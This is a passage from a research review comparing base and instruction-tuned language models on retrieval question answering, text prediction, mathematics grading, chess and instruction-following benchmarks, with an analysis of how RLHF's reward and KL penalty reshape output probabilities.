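| Original | Natural Questions | 28.4 | 19.1 | 1.2 |
| Original | TriviaQA | 60.1 | 42.2 | 21.4 |
| No "NO-RES" rule | Natural Questions | 30.2 | 26.0 | 2.3 |
| No "NO-RES" rule | TriviaQA | 61.6 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| With proof | Natural Questions | 31.9 | 28.5 | 6.8 |
| With proof | TriviaQA | 59.7 | 50.6 | 13.2 |

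Dropping the rule removed more than half of the plain-text gap on both datasets. Cuconasu and colleagues call the tuned models' improvement slight, which fits Mistral and Falcon but not Llama 2. The base model still led by 4 to 8 points, and neither the rule nor the template can explain that lead.

With the proof prompt, base models won all eight plain-text comparisons, including the one that Mistral's tuned version had won before. The prompt changed the length limit, the instructions and the number of examples at once, so it's impossible to tell which change mattered. But the longer limit wasn't enough to make the templated models perform well.

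The researchers also measured how often a model's answer, right or wrong, appeared inside its own proof. With one passage from Natural Questions, the rate was 36.7% for the Mistral base model, 50.1% for the tuned version on plain text and 16.0% for the tuned version with its template. For Llama 2 and Llama 3 with templates, the rate never exceeded 1.6%. An answer that starts "The answer to the question is" fails this check because those words aren't in the passage. The near-zero rates may therefore come more from extra wording in the answers than from an inability to quote evidence.

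It is unclear whether the base model's advantage on retrieved documents has faded since Llama 3. İrsoy and colleagues' benchmark includes the same two question sets with retrieved passages, one solved example and no "NO-RES" rule. On Natural Questions, the best mixture moved towards the tuned model, from λ = 3/8 for Llama 3 8B to 7/8 for Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, it stayed close to the base model, at 2/8 for Llama 3 8B and 1/8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

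### Continuing ordinary text

Base models have a clearer advantage when the task is to predict or continue a document rather than answer a question. The usual measure is perplexity, which equals *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), a study of where language models differ in their predictions, Llama 2 7B Chat's perplexity was more than 4 points higher than its base model's. An OLMo 7B model tuned with DPO was nearly 3 points worse than its base.

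The study sorted the differences between the two Llama models into 26 recurring kinds of context, and despite its losses elsewhere, the chat version predicted better in 17 of them. In both model families, the tuned models were better at predicting conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions. Tuning had shifted what the models predict well towards the sort of text assistants write.

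Style follows the same pattern. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compared English text from various models with text by human writers, and the Llama 3.1 base model came closest to the human text overall. However, results also depend on temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a mode that continues text, did very well at a temperature of 1 on the measures where most models failed, but came second to last at a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most probable token.

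### Mathematics and clinical calculation

The largest reported gaps on reasoning tasks come from Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They compared eight pairs, from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (Math-500) and clinical calculations (MedCalc). On GSM8K without examples, the Llama 3 70B base model led its tuned version by 32.67 points. With eight solved examples the lead shrank to 3.86 points, and in some other pairs the tuned model moved ahead. Here are four of the eight pairs, in per cent:

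| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns, but the required output format may explain some of their results. Without examples, the tuned Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, did much worse than the tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Kimi K2 is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic, especially since eight examples raised its score to 95.8%. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and their answer inside a JSON object, a structured format for computer programs. Base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out their answers. The solved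 examples may have helped the tuned models mainly by showing what the answer field should contain, though the paper has no breakdown of errors that would settle this.

The sampling also differed. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem and needed only one success. For a base model, the researchers took the 20 most probable first tokens and had the model continue from each, which guaranteed 20 different openings. For a tuned model, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. That temperature raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power of 20 (1/0.05), so a token that was 1.5 times as probable as another becomes more than 3,000 times as probable. The tuned model's attempts must therefore often have been nearly identical.

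This matters a great deal when any success counts. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of five. Twenty independent attempts will include at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-0.2)^{20}\approx 0.99,$$

but twenty copies of one attempt will succeed only 20% of the time. Guessing helps too. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a critique of this kind of scoring, describes a probability task with only 30 different answers in its test set, on which a base model reached a perfect score when it had 8,192 attempts. Munjal and colleagues left a test with identical sampling for future work, so their GSM8K results can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of more varied attempts.

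Changing the grader also had a large effect. On Math-500, the standard grading program put the Qwen3 14B base model 10.8 points ahead of its tuned version. A different program, Math-Verify, cut this lead to 0.8 points, and the Qwen3 8B base model's 12.4-point lead disappeared. The researchers read some of the responses and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct fraction because of the typesetting command used to display it, and that both programs had rejected a bare "C" where the answer key had "(C)". With Math-Verify, no base model led by more than 0.8 points on Math-500, even though the sampling favoured base models there too. The tuned Llama 3B led its base model by 30.6 points.

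MedCalc looks like the strongest evidence for base models, which led in six of eight pairs without examples and in seven of eight with one example. But some of the published numbers seem to be wrong. The two biggest leads without examples belong to SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B. These two base models have the same results to two decimal places in six of the seven question categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh, even though different organisations trained them and their GSM8K scores are 30 points apart. They are also the only base models whose MedCalc score fell when the prompt included an example. In addition, the one-example results for the smallest Qwen3 base model are identical to the no-example results for the 8-billion-parameter one. No corrected version seems to have appeared by December 2026. The remaining MedCalc leads may be genuine, but they come from the same unequal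 sampling.

### Direct questions without examples

When a prompt simply asks a question, base models have no consistent lead. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models know US population statistics. A typical question asks whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with the options "A. yes" and "B. no". The researchers took the model's probabilities for the two letters and rescaled them to sum to 1. If "A" has a probability of 0.01 and "B" 0.03, the model's estimate is that 25% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so preambles and length limits can't affect the result.

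One study compared base and tuned versions in five model families on 94 tasks that combined several traits, such as diabetes by age and income. On average, the tuned version matched or beat the base version in every family. On individual tasks, tuning often raised a score from zero and less often lowered one. In the main text, the researchers conclude more cautiously that tuning doesn't substantially change performance.

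This seems to conflict with the overconfidence that tuned models showed on the Spectrum Suite, but the scoring is different. The score is

$$S=100\times\max\left(1-\frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{naive}}},\,0\right),$$

where *D* adds up the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. The naive estimate is either an even split or complete certainty in the more common answer, whichever is closer to the truth. Suppose the true figure is 30%. The even split is off by 0.2 on each option, so its distance is 0.4. An estimate of 25% has a distance of 0.1 and scores 75. An estimate of 2% scores zero, and so does one of 90%. Beyond a certain point, more overconfidence costs nothing, whereas loss keeps growing. Scores were also low for every model, so a tie can mean that both versions did badly.

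*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of task. Seven base models and their tuned versions applied written definitions to 300 test items, with the same set-up for both. On nearly every mechanical rule, such as whether an item is shorter than the median, the base models did no better than their tuned versions. This fits the idea that tuned models are at least as good when the task is stated outright.

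### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Comparing the weights of two models requires giving both the same input. In practice this means plain text, because base models may not be able to use a chat template at all. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. *LLM DNA* (2025), a study of how to trace which models descend from which, recommends omitting templates when comparing base and chat models so that both go through the same interface.

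Plain text can put a tuned model at a disadvantage, though, as Llama 3's random output showed. The chat template can also lower accuracy, as it did for all six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). A study should therefore report the tuned model's results with and without the template, as Maczan did. The better result shows what a user could get from the model.

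Grading programs should recognize the same answer wherever a model writes it. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how answer placement affected scores in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pairing a base model with a version of it given reasoning training on mathematics. Under public grading programs, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than their base models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. When Lyu regraded the same responses with a program that accepted an answer in either a typeset box or a sentence, the gain fell to 4.0 points. In the comparisons with a clear gain, 82% of it came from where the models wrote their answers. The base models mostly wrote sentences like "The correct answer is B", while the trained models more often used the box, which the public programs checked first.

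Here the grading error lowered the scores of the base models, whereas on Math-500 it lowered those of the tuned Qwen3 models, so readers can't apply a standard correction to a published gap. The bias also depends on the models, and Lyu found almost none in a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe. The safest check is to grade the stored responses again with another method. When language models replaced Lyu's program as the grader, the share due to format was 77%, close to the original figure.

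Both models also need the same number of attempts, the same limit on answer length, and sampling settings that make their attempts similarly varied. Identical settings may not produce similar variety, because tuning often concentrates probability on fewer responses. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a higher temperature made a reinforcement-trained model's attempts more varied, which improved its success rate over many attempts. One remedy is to report the single-attempt success rate along with results at several temperatures.

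The scoring should also match the instructions. If the prompt requires "NO-RES" when the passages lack an answer, the scoring should count "NO-RES" as correct in those cases. Otherwise, models that follow the prompt more closely will get lower scores.

The hardest thing to equalise between base and tuned models is how clearly the prompt calls for a correct answer. Chan and colleagues point out that in tuning data, the text after the assistant marker is always meant to be a successful response, so the marker signals that a correct answer should follow. A base model given only a question has no such signal. Solved examples partly supply one, but they also show the tuned model what form the answer should take. Testing with different numbers of examples, including none, would show whether a gap comes from the task itself or from how well each model recognised it.

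## Why would training a model to be helpful narrow the formats it handles?

Tuned models predict ordinary documents worse than their base models do, and many are overconfident about survey answers. Developers don't intend either effect, but both could result from how RLHF balances increasing reward against staying close to the starting model.

### How the reward changes the odds

For a prompt *x*, RLHF looks for the distribution of responses π that maximises

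$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward *r* of the model's responses *y*. The second is the penalty for differing from the reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

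The best possible π has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, use this formula to replace *r* in the objective, which then becomes −β KL(π‖π\*) + β ln *Z*(*x*). The second part doesn't depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this solution.

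*Z*(*x*) cancels out when comparing two responses *a* and *b*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a prompt asks for the answer as a single uppercase word. The reference model does this 60% of the time and otherwise writes a friendly sentence, so the odds of the requested format are 1.5 to 1. If the reward model scores the friendly sentence 1 unit higher and β is 0.5, the odds shrink by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. They end up at 0.2 to 1, a probability of about 17%. Other values give these results:

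| Response with the higher reward | β | Probability of the requested format |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sentence, by 1 unit | 0.5 | 17% |
| Friendly sentence, by 1 unit | 0.2 | 1% |
| Neither | any | 60% |
| Requested format, by 1 unit | 0.5 | 92% |
| Requested format, by 1 unit | 0.2 | 99.6% |

In the usual way of fitting a reward model, a one-unit difference in reward means that labellers would choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. With β at 0.2, training turns that moderate preference into near-certainty. The same effect favours the odd format when labellers check whether a response kept to the prompt's constraints, so whether RLHF harms a format depends on what the reward covers.

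A reward can also narrow a model's answers even if it has no bias about format. In the earlier survey question, the three options attract 50%, 30% and 20% of people. If the reference model gives exactly those probabilities and the reward model scores the most popular option 1 unit above the others, then at β = 0.5 that option's probability rises to 88%, and the average loss rises from 1.03 to 1.46. The overconfidence on the Spectrum Suite could have arisen this way.

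The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. It also treats each prompt separately. If tuning never included a half-finished news report, no reward applies to one, and the model's response to it depends on how training on other prompts changed the shared weights. The formula can't predict that effect, so researchers have to measure it.

### Predicting text and acting on a request

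*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, web pages, and news stories and scientific papers that appeared after the models' release. The tuned models had consistently higher perplexity, meaning they predicted the text worse, even on collections of instructions and chat conversations, which look much more like tuning data. RLHF rewards a model for producing responses that score well, and a model can do that while becoming worse at estimating what people write.

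The researchers then trained both versions further on text from the same collections and tested them again, and the tuned models still did worse. Li and colleagues conclude only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover, and they leave open whether the information is still in the weights.

Higher perplexity could reflect overconfidence alone, with the model still ranking possible next words as well as before. To check this, the researchers had Llama 2 predict the last word of story passages and counted how many wrong tokens it ranked above the right one. After tuning, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion one, so tuning had also damaged the ranking. But for someone who uses only the model's top choice, the damage was slight in the larger model, whose first guess was right 67.6% of the time before tuning and 66.5% after.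 In the smaller model, first-guess accuracy fell from 68.4% to 56.7%.

Tuned models are extremely predictable when they continue their own writing. Their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models continuing their own writing. But on text written by people, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. So the extreme narrowness appears once a tuned model has begun to write in its own way.

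Li and colleagues also found that the tuned model repeated passages across its responses to the same prompt. They drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, such as a request to compare Python with JavaScript, and adjusted the sampling so that the base and tuned models had about the same overall variety of word sequences. The tuned model's most common ten-token sequence still appeared in about 60% of the responses to a prompt. Long identical passages recurred in the same order, with more varied text between them. The researchers call these passages anchor spans and think they serve as an implicit outline.

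From this, Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off between predicting and acting may be fundamental, because a model with limited capacity must give up some of one ability to get the other. A long answer has many chances to go wrong. If each token independently has a 1% chance of derailing the answer, a 500-token answer stays on track with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Cutting the risk per token to 0.1% raises this to 61%. A model that acts towards a goal therefore benefits from writing text whose continuation it can predict. A good predictor, however, has to represent all the uncertainty in real documents, including incoherent ones.

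The argument works for a single context. After a half-written answer, a model can't be nearly certain of the next token and also spread its probability over the full range of things people might write. But a language model's output depends on its prompt, so in principle its predictions could be narrow after the marker that opens an assistant's turn and broad in the middle of a news report. Li and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that prompts almost never specify the wanted behaviour completely and that a single incoherent token can easily disrupt a base model's output. These points explain why a base model makes a poor assistant, but not why a tuned model couldn't go back to predicting a document when the prompt is obviously part of one.

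Evidence from two model families from 2023 and 2024 isn't enough to show whether limited capacity forces the loss. The training recipe clearly matters to some extent, since Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced their alignment tax by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. If the trade-off were mainly about capacity, it should also shrink as models grow, but the evidence from the story-passage test is mixed. The drop in correct first guesses was much smaller at 70 billion parameters, while the average number of wrong guesses rose by about the same amount at both sizes.

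### Evidence that tuning changes little

Other research suggests that tuning barely alters a model. Lin and colleagues gave 1,000 requests to tuned models, which always chose the most probable next token. For each token, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's choice. For Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of base and tuned models with 7 billion parameters, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three.

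Those few tokens were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "Thank", "Remember" and "sorry". Words that carried information, like the name of a dog breed, usually matched the base model's choice. The researchers also made base models act as assistants without further training, using a prompt with fixed instructions and three carefully written examples. With this prompt, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their officially tuned versions on the study's own ratings.

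This is consistent with the losses in *Predicting vs. Acting* because the two studies measured opposite directions. Lin and colleagues tested whether a base model can predict an assistant's answers, while the perplexity tests measured whether an assistant can predict other text. Li and colleagues compared the two directions more directly by training linear classifiers to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity. The base model's activity predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's activity predicted the base model's text. Both sets of results make sense if the tuned model's usual output is a small part of what the base model can produce.

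A small share of changed tokens can also greatly affect format. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences at the start of a response, where a model begins either a bare label or a polite sentence. The first token may be the whole of a one-word answer, so a model could match its base version on 95% of tokens in long responses and still fail a test that requires a single word.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how little training it takes to turn a base model into something like an assistant. They trained Llama 2 7B and an early OLMo 7B on one narrow task at a time, such as writing a poem from its title or a short Python program from a description. They gave each trained model ordinary requests, and a judge model compared its responses with those of the same base model tuned on about 1,000 varied requests. A win rate of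 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B, win rate | OLMo 7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Varied responses with the requests removed | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could explain in plain prose how US states got their names. Models trained on varied responses without the matching requests did almost as well as fully tuned ones, so most of the link between a request and a suitable response must come from pretraining. Llama 2 reached a win rate of 24.4% without any change to its weights when three handwritten rules made it more likely to stop as its response grew longer, adjusted the probabilities of 15 words, and discouraged repetition.

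These results suggest that a base model needs very little change to behave like an assistant. OLMo is the better evidence because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining. But a win rate of 20% to 30% is well short of parity, and the judge rated the quality of answers to ordinary requests. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether the newly trained models could still continue a document or follow an odd pattern.

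In the study, the models trained on mathematics often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as the training solutions do to mark their final result. The models trained on chess games answered almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the response very predictable. A format from the tuning data can therefore appear in other answers or, in an extreme case, replace them, though training on poems or code had no such dramatic effect.

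A third kind of evidence comes from comparing which tasks base and tuned models can do. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych instruction-tuned 90 models from Llama 2 and Mistral bases for *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They compared the tuned models, prompted without examples, with base models given solved examples in the prompt. Scores across tasks were significantly correlated, so tasks that were hard for one kind of model tended to be hard for the other. On the hardest tasks from outside the tuning data, neither kind did better than chance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning extends what a base model can do without giving it fundamentally new abilities.

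This correlation can't show that tuning does no harm. If tuning lowered every score by ten points, the tasks would stay in the same order and the rank correlation would be perfect. The tuning also used only supervised training on standard language tasks, with no reward model to favour one style over another. The study supports the idea that base and tuned models share the same underlying skills, but it leaves open how easily an unusual prompt elicits them.

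### Chess: erased or hidden?

If tuning makes a model fail at an unusual format, the ability might be gone from the weights, or it might remain but be hard to elicit. Chess is a useful test case because a game can be written as plain text. In standard notation, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" records the first three moves, and a model that continues the record is playing chess. Every move is either legal or illegal, and chess programs can judge how good it is.

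In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton (2023) reported on social media that it played chess at around 1800 Elo, the rating of a strong club player, when given a list of moves in the style of a grandmaster game. GPT-4, a chat model, had earlier lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead. Slatton blamed RLHF for GPT-4's failure.

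Larger tests confirmed the completion model's strength. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) collected 878 games and estimated the model's rating at about 1750. The model produced an illegal move in 16% of its games against the chess program Stockfish, but in most of these cases the "move" was a final score such as "1-0", which is how a game record ends when a player resigns. The model was nearly always losing at the time. Acher found the chat models much more brittle and took this as evidence that chat training makes GPT models worse at chess.

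One problem with that conclusion is that the models differed in their prompts as well as their weights. The completion model received a game record with a header from a world championship match, while the chat models received the moves as separate messages, because they tended to answer a plain record with explanations. An older completion model, text-davinci-003, made illegal moves in 72 of its 73 games, so being able to continue text isn't enough to play chess well. Carlini (2023) also points out in *Playing chess with large language models* that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is itself instruction-tuned. OpenAI never released its base model, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of tuning by comparing the two.

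Carlini also showed that this model, whatever its tuning involved, still behaved much like a predictor of documents, continuing even unusual ones according to their context. When White brought the king out on the second move, an opening played as a joke, the model copied it, which is a terrible move but a likely one in such a game. The model also solved only about half as many chess puzzles when an implausible series of moves led to the same positions.

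*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) reports that small changes to the prompt moved the illegal-move rate of the chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo, between about 5% and just over 25%. The completion model's rate was at most 0.25%. Yet with the best prompts, the quality of the chat model's moves was statistically indistinguishable from the completion model's, at least in positions where every version played legally, which were probably the easier ones. The chat model apparently still had much of the skill but used it less reliably.

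Further training on chess removed most of the differences in performance between prompts that gave the game as one block of text. The model remained clearly worse after the same kind of training when the moves came as alternating chat messages. No version of the chat model made legal moves as often as the completion model. A poor format can therefore keep a model from fully using an ability even after training meant to recover it, although more training might have closed the gap.

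Other model families showed no comparable gap. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024), the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish's weakest setting, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. Llama 3.1 70B and its tuned version both struggled, according to the technology site Dataconomy. Tuning could still be harmful, since a base model that plays badly has little skill to lose. The prompt also suited base models poorly because it was a request rather than a game record to continue. Every model received the same instruction to act as a grandmaster and choose a move, as Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes.

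Differences in pretraining data probably explain much of the contrast between families. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) cites an OpenAI statement that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data were all between players rated 1800 or higher. If other developers used fewer games, or games between weaker players, their base models would have had less to learn from.

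The same post by Willison summarises a second round of tests, in which Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two prompt changes that helped most were including three examples of a position with a valid reply and having the model repeat all the previous moves before adding its own. Three examples are too few to teach a model chess, so the skill must already have been in the weights. Repeating the moves also puts the game record inside the model's own response, so the model is again continuing a document when it produces the next move. But GPT-4o is a newer model, and its unreleased base version might play better still.

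The chess evidence suggests that tuning hid the ability rather than erased it. The steerability that Dierking and colleagues trained away was also largely recoverable. The general ability to predict text seems more seriously damaged, because Li and colleagues couldn't restore it by training on the same kind of text they tested. But even a hidden ability can make a model unreliable in practice, because someone who types in a chess game and gets an illegal move has no way of knowing that three examples and a repeated move list would have produced a good one.

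## Are tuned models better at obeying format rules stated in words?

Tuned models obey format rules stated in words, such as "reply in JSON" or "use at most 50 words", more often than their base versions do, and rewording a question changes their answers less. Tuning gives them direct practice at following such requests, so this is where they should compare best with base models. When the only difficulty is the form of the answer, users can state that form outright, whereas they had to use trial and error to find the kind of prompt the chess models needed to play well. But tuned models' success depends on how closely a rule resembles the ones they practised, and some large tuned models can't reliably answer with a single letter when told to.

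### Checking rules by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of whether models follow rules that a program can check. A request for a funny tone would not qualify, because people may disagree about whether a response meets it. The test has 541 prompts, each of which adds one or more of 25 kinds of rule to an ordinary task. These include a minimum number of words, a set number of uses of a given letter, a list of forbidden words, JSON output, and a ban on commas.

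Suppose a prompt asks for three bakery names, in lowercase letters only and without commas, and a model responds:

> Here are three ideas:
>
> golden crust
>
> the daily loaf
>
> rye and shine

The response follows the rule against commas, but its capital "H" breaks the other rule. IFEval reports both the share of rules followed, which is one out of two here, and the share of prompts on which the model followed every rule. This response counts as a failure on the second measure.

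Both measures also have a loose version, in which the program tries every combination of three edits: removing asterisks used for bold or italics, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. A response passes a rule if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. Without its first line, the bakery response follows both rules. But loose scoring can be too generous, because deleting a line may bring an overlong response under its word limit.

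Whether IFEval's strict or loose check matters more depends on whether a person or a program reads the output. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON that follows the words "Sure, here is the answer:". This output passes the loose check but fails the strict one, and software that expects pure JSON couldn't read it. Both checks measure only format compliance, not whether the content is true or useful.

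### Base and tuned scores on familiar rules

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, ran IFEval on the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base models received the plain request with nothing added. These are the percentages of prompts on which each model followed every rule:

| Llama 2 size | Base, strict | Chat, strict | Base, loose | Chat, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
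| 7B | 17.9 | 29.8 | 24.0 | 40.5 |
| 13B | 19.0 | 32.7 | 28.3 | 44.7 |
| 70B | 21.1 | 36.4 | 29.9 | 43.6 |

The chat models scored 12 to 17 points higher than the base models, and the smallest chat model beat the largest base model. Some of the base models' successes were probably accidental, since a rambling continuation can easily exceed a minimum length or avoid a forbidden word.

Tuning doesn't always produce this gain. Huang and colleagues also ran their own SFT on the Llama 2 base models, once with 1,000 carefully handwritten examples and once with 56,000 examples generated by GPT-4. The 70B base model averaged 30.9% across IFEval's four scores. It averaged 31.0% after tuning on the small dataset and 43.5% after tuning on the large one, close to the official chat model's 45.5%. At 7B and 13B, the small dataset made the models slightly worse than their base versions. *What Makes Good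 Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also found that small, carefully selected datasets didn't match the full data on IFEval, even though they helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality. Learning to obey many different rules seems to take broader training than learning to sound like an assistant, which a model can do from a thousand examples.

### Rules that models haven't practised

By 2025, IFEval was becoming less useful as a test. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every rule in 76.9% of prompts, and two years later some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Developers had also begun to train on its rules. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites the Nemotron-4 340B report, which describes generating tuning data from IFEval's list of rule types.

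To find out whether models had learned to follow rules in general, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, with 58 new rules and 300 prompts. They collected some rules from users and wrote others themselves, and attached most of them to unpublished requests from real chatbot conversations. One rule requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, another forbids all spaces and line breaks, and a third requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Scores were far lower than on IFEval:

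| Tuned model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 |

Larger models struggled too. Qwen3 32B, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's rules. But they also chose rules to be challenging, so the drop reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Writing successive words in alphabetical order is harder than avoiding commas, however much practice a model has had. Some rules also interfere with the task, even though the researchers checked the prompts by hand to remove outright conflicts. For example, nobody can write a normal tiramisu recipe without repeating a word, and a model that breaks such a rule to give a usable recipe may be serving the user better.

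Their training experiments separate familiarity from difficulty more cleanly. In one, they trained a model on the same types of rule as the test, but with numbers that never overlapped with the test's. For example, the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

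In another experiment, the researchers left a whole category of rules out of training. The IFEval score fell most when they left out rules about length or keywords, and barely changed when they left out rules about capital letters or about layout features such as titles and bullet points. The model may have learned those last two kinds earlier, during SFT and DPO. Training on some kinds of rules evidently helps the model follow others, but how much it helps varies by kind.

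Pyatkin and colleagues give no IFBench scores for base models, saying that these models lack a chat template. They could have tested them anyway, as Huang and colleagues had already done with IFEval. The IFBench results therefore show that tuned models do much worse on its rules, but not how they compare with their base versions, which could well score even lower.

These scores date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Researchers were still using both tests in August 2026, when *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) described IFBench as the more challenging. But IFBench also comes with 29 separate training rules and programs to check them, and *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer test, notes that these programs can serve directly as rewards. If developers train more on such rules, a high IFBench score will be weaker evidence that a model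 can follow unfamiliar ones.

### Fifteen ways to ask the same question

A rule can also be easy to follow in one wording and hard in another. The main evidence on rewording comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve from BLOOM, an open multilingual family. There were five sets of tasks:

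- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams
- naming the largest city within some distance of another city
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as reordering a list of drugs or moving the times in a schedule

Each set had 15 phrasings, drawn from or inspired by sources such as textbooks and exams. One addition prompt began "Make the addition of", and another was an unfinished sentence that gave two numbers and ended with "is". The models always chose the most probable next token. The researchers used pattern-matching programs to sort about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

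In nine of the study's pairs, the base and tuned models have the same pretraining and size. Three are Llama 2 pairs, whose chat versions went through RLHF and safety training. The other six are BLOOM pairs, whose tuned versions had only SFT on a large mix of tasks.

Tuned models were correct more often and more stable across phrasings. The stability measure is

$$s=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{correct on } p'\mid \text{correct on } p)+P(\text{not correct on } p'\mid \text{not correct on } p)\big],$$

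where *p* and *p*′ are two randomly chosen phrasings of the same question. The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 100. Suppose one model answers two thirds of the questions correctly in all 15 phrasings and the rest in none. It scores 100. Another model answers every question correctly in 10 of the 15 phrasings. Its two probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so *s* is 0.5, which becomes 0 after rescaling, although both models have the same accuracy.

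Tuning made the GPT family much more stable across different prompt wordings, while the change in LLaMA was smaller. Wording still mattered for the tuned models on some questions, both easy and hard. The LLaMA base models and the largest GPT-3 model could solve some easy problems only with certain phrasings, so the wrong prompt can also hide an ability these models have.

Tuned models also gave more wrong answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a base model might answer 30 correctly, answer 30 incorrectly and avoid 40. If its tuned version answers 45 correctly, answers 50 incorrectly and avoids 5, it is more accurate, but wrong answers make up 91% of its failures instead of 43%.

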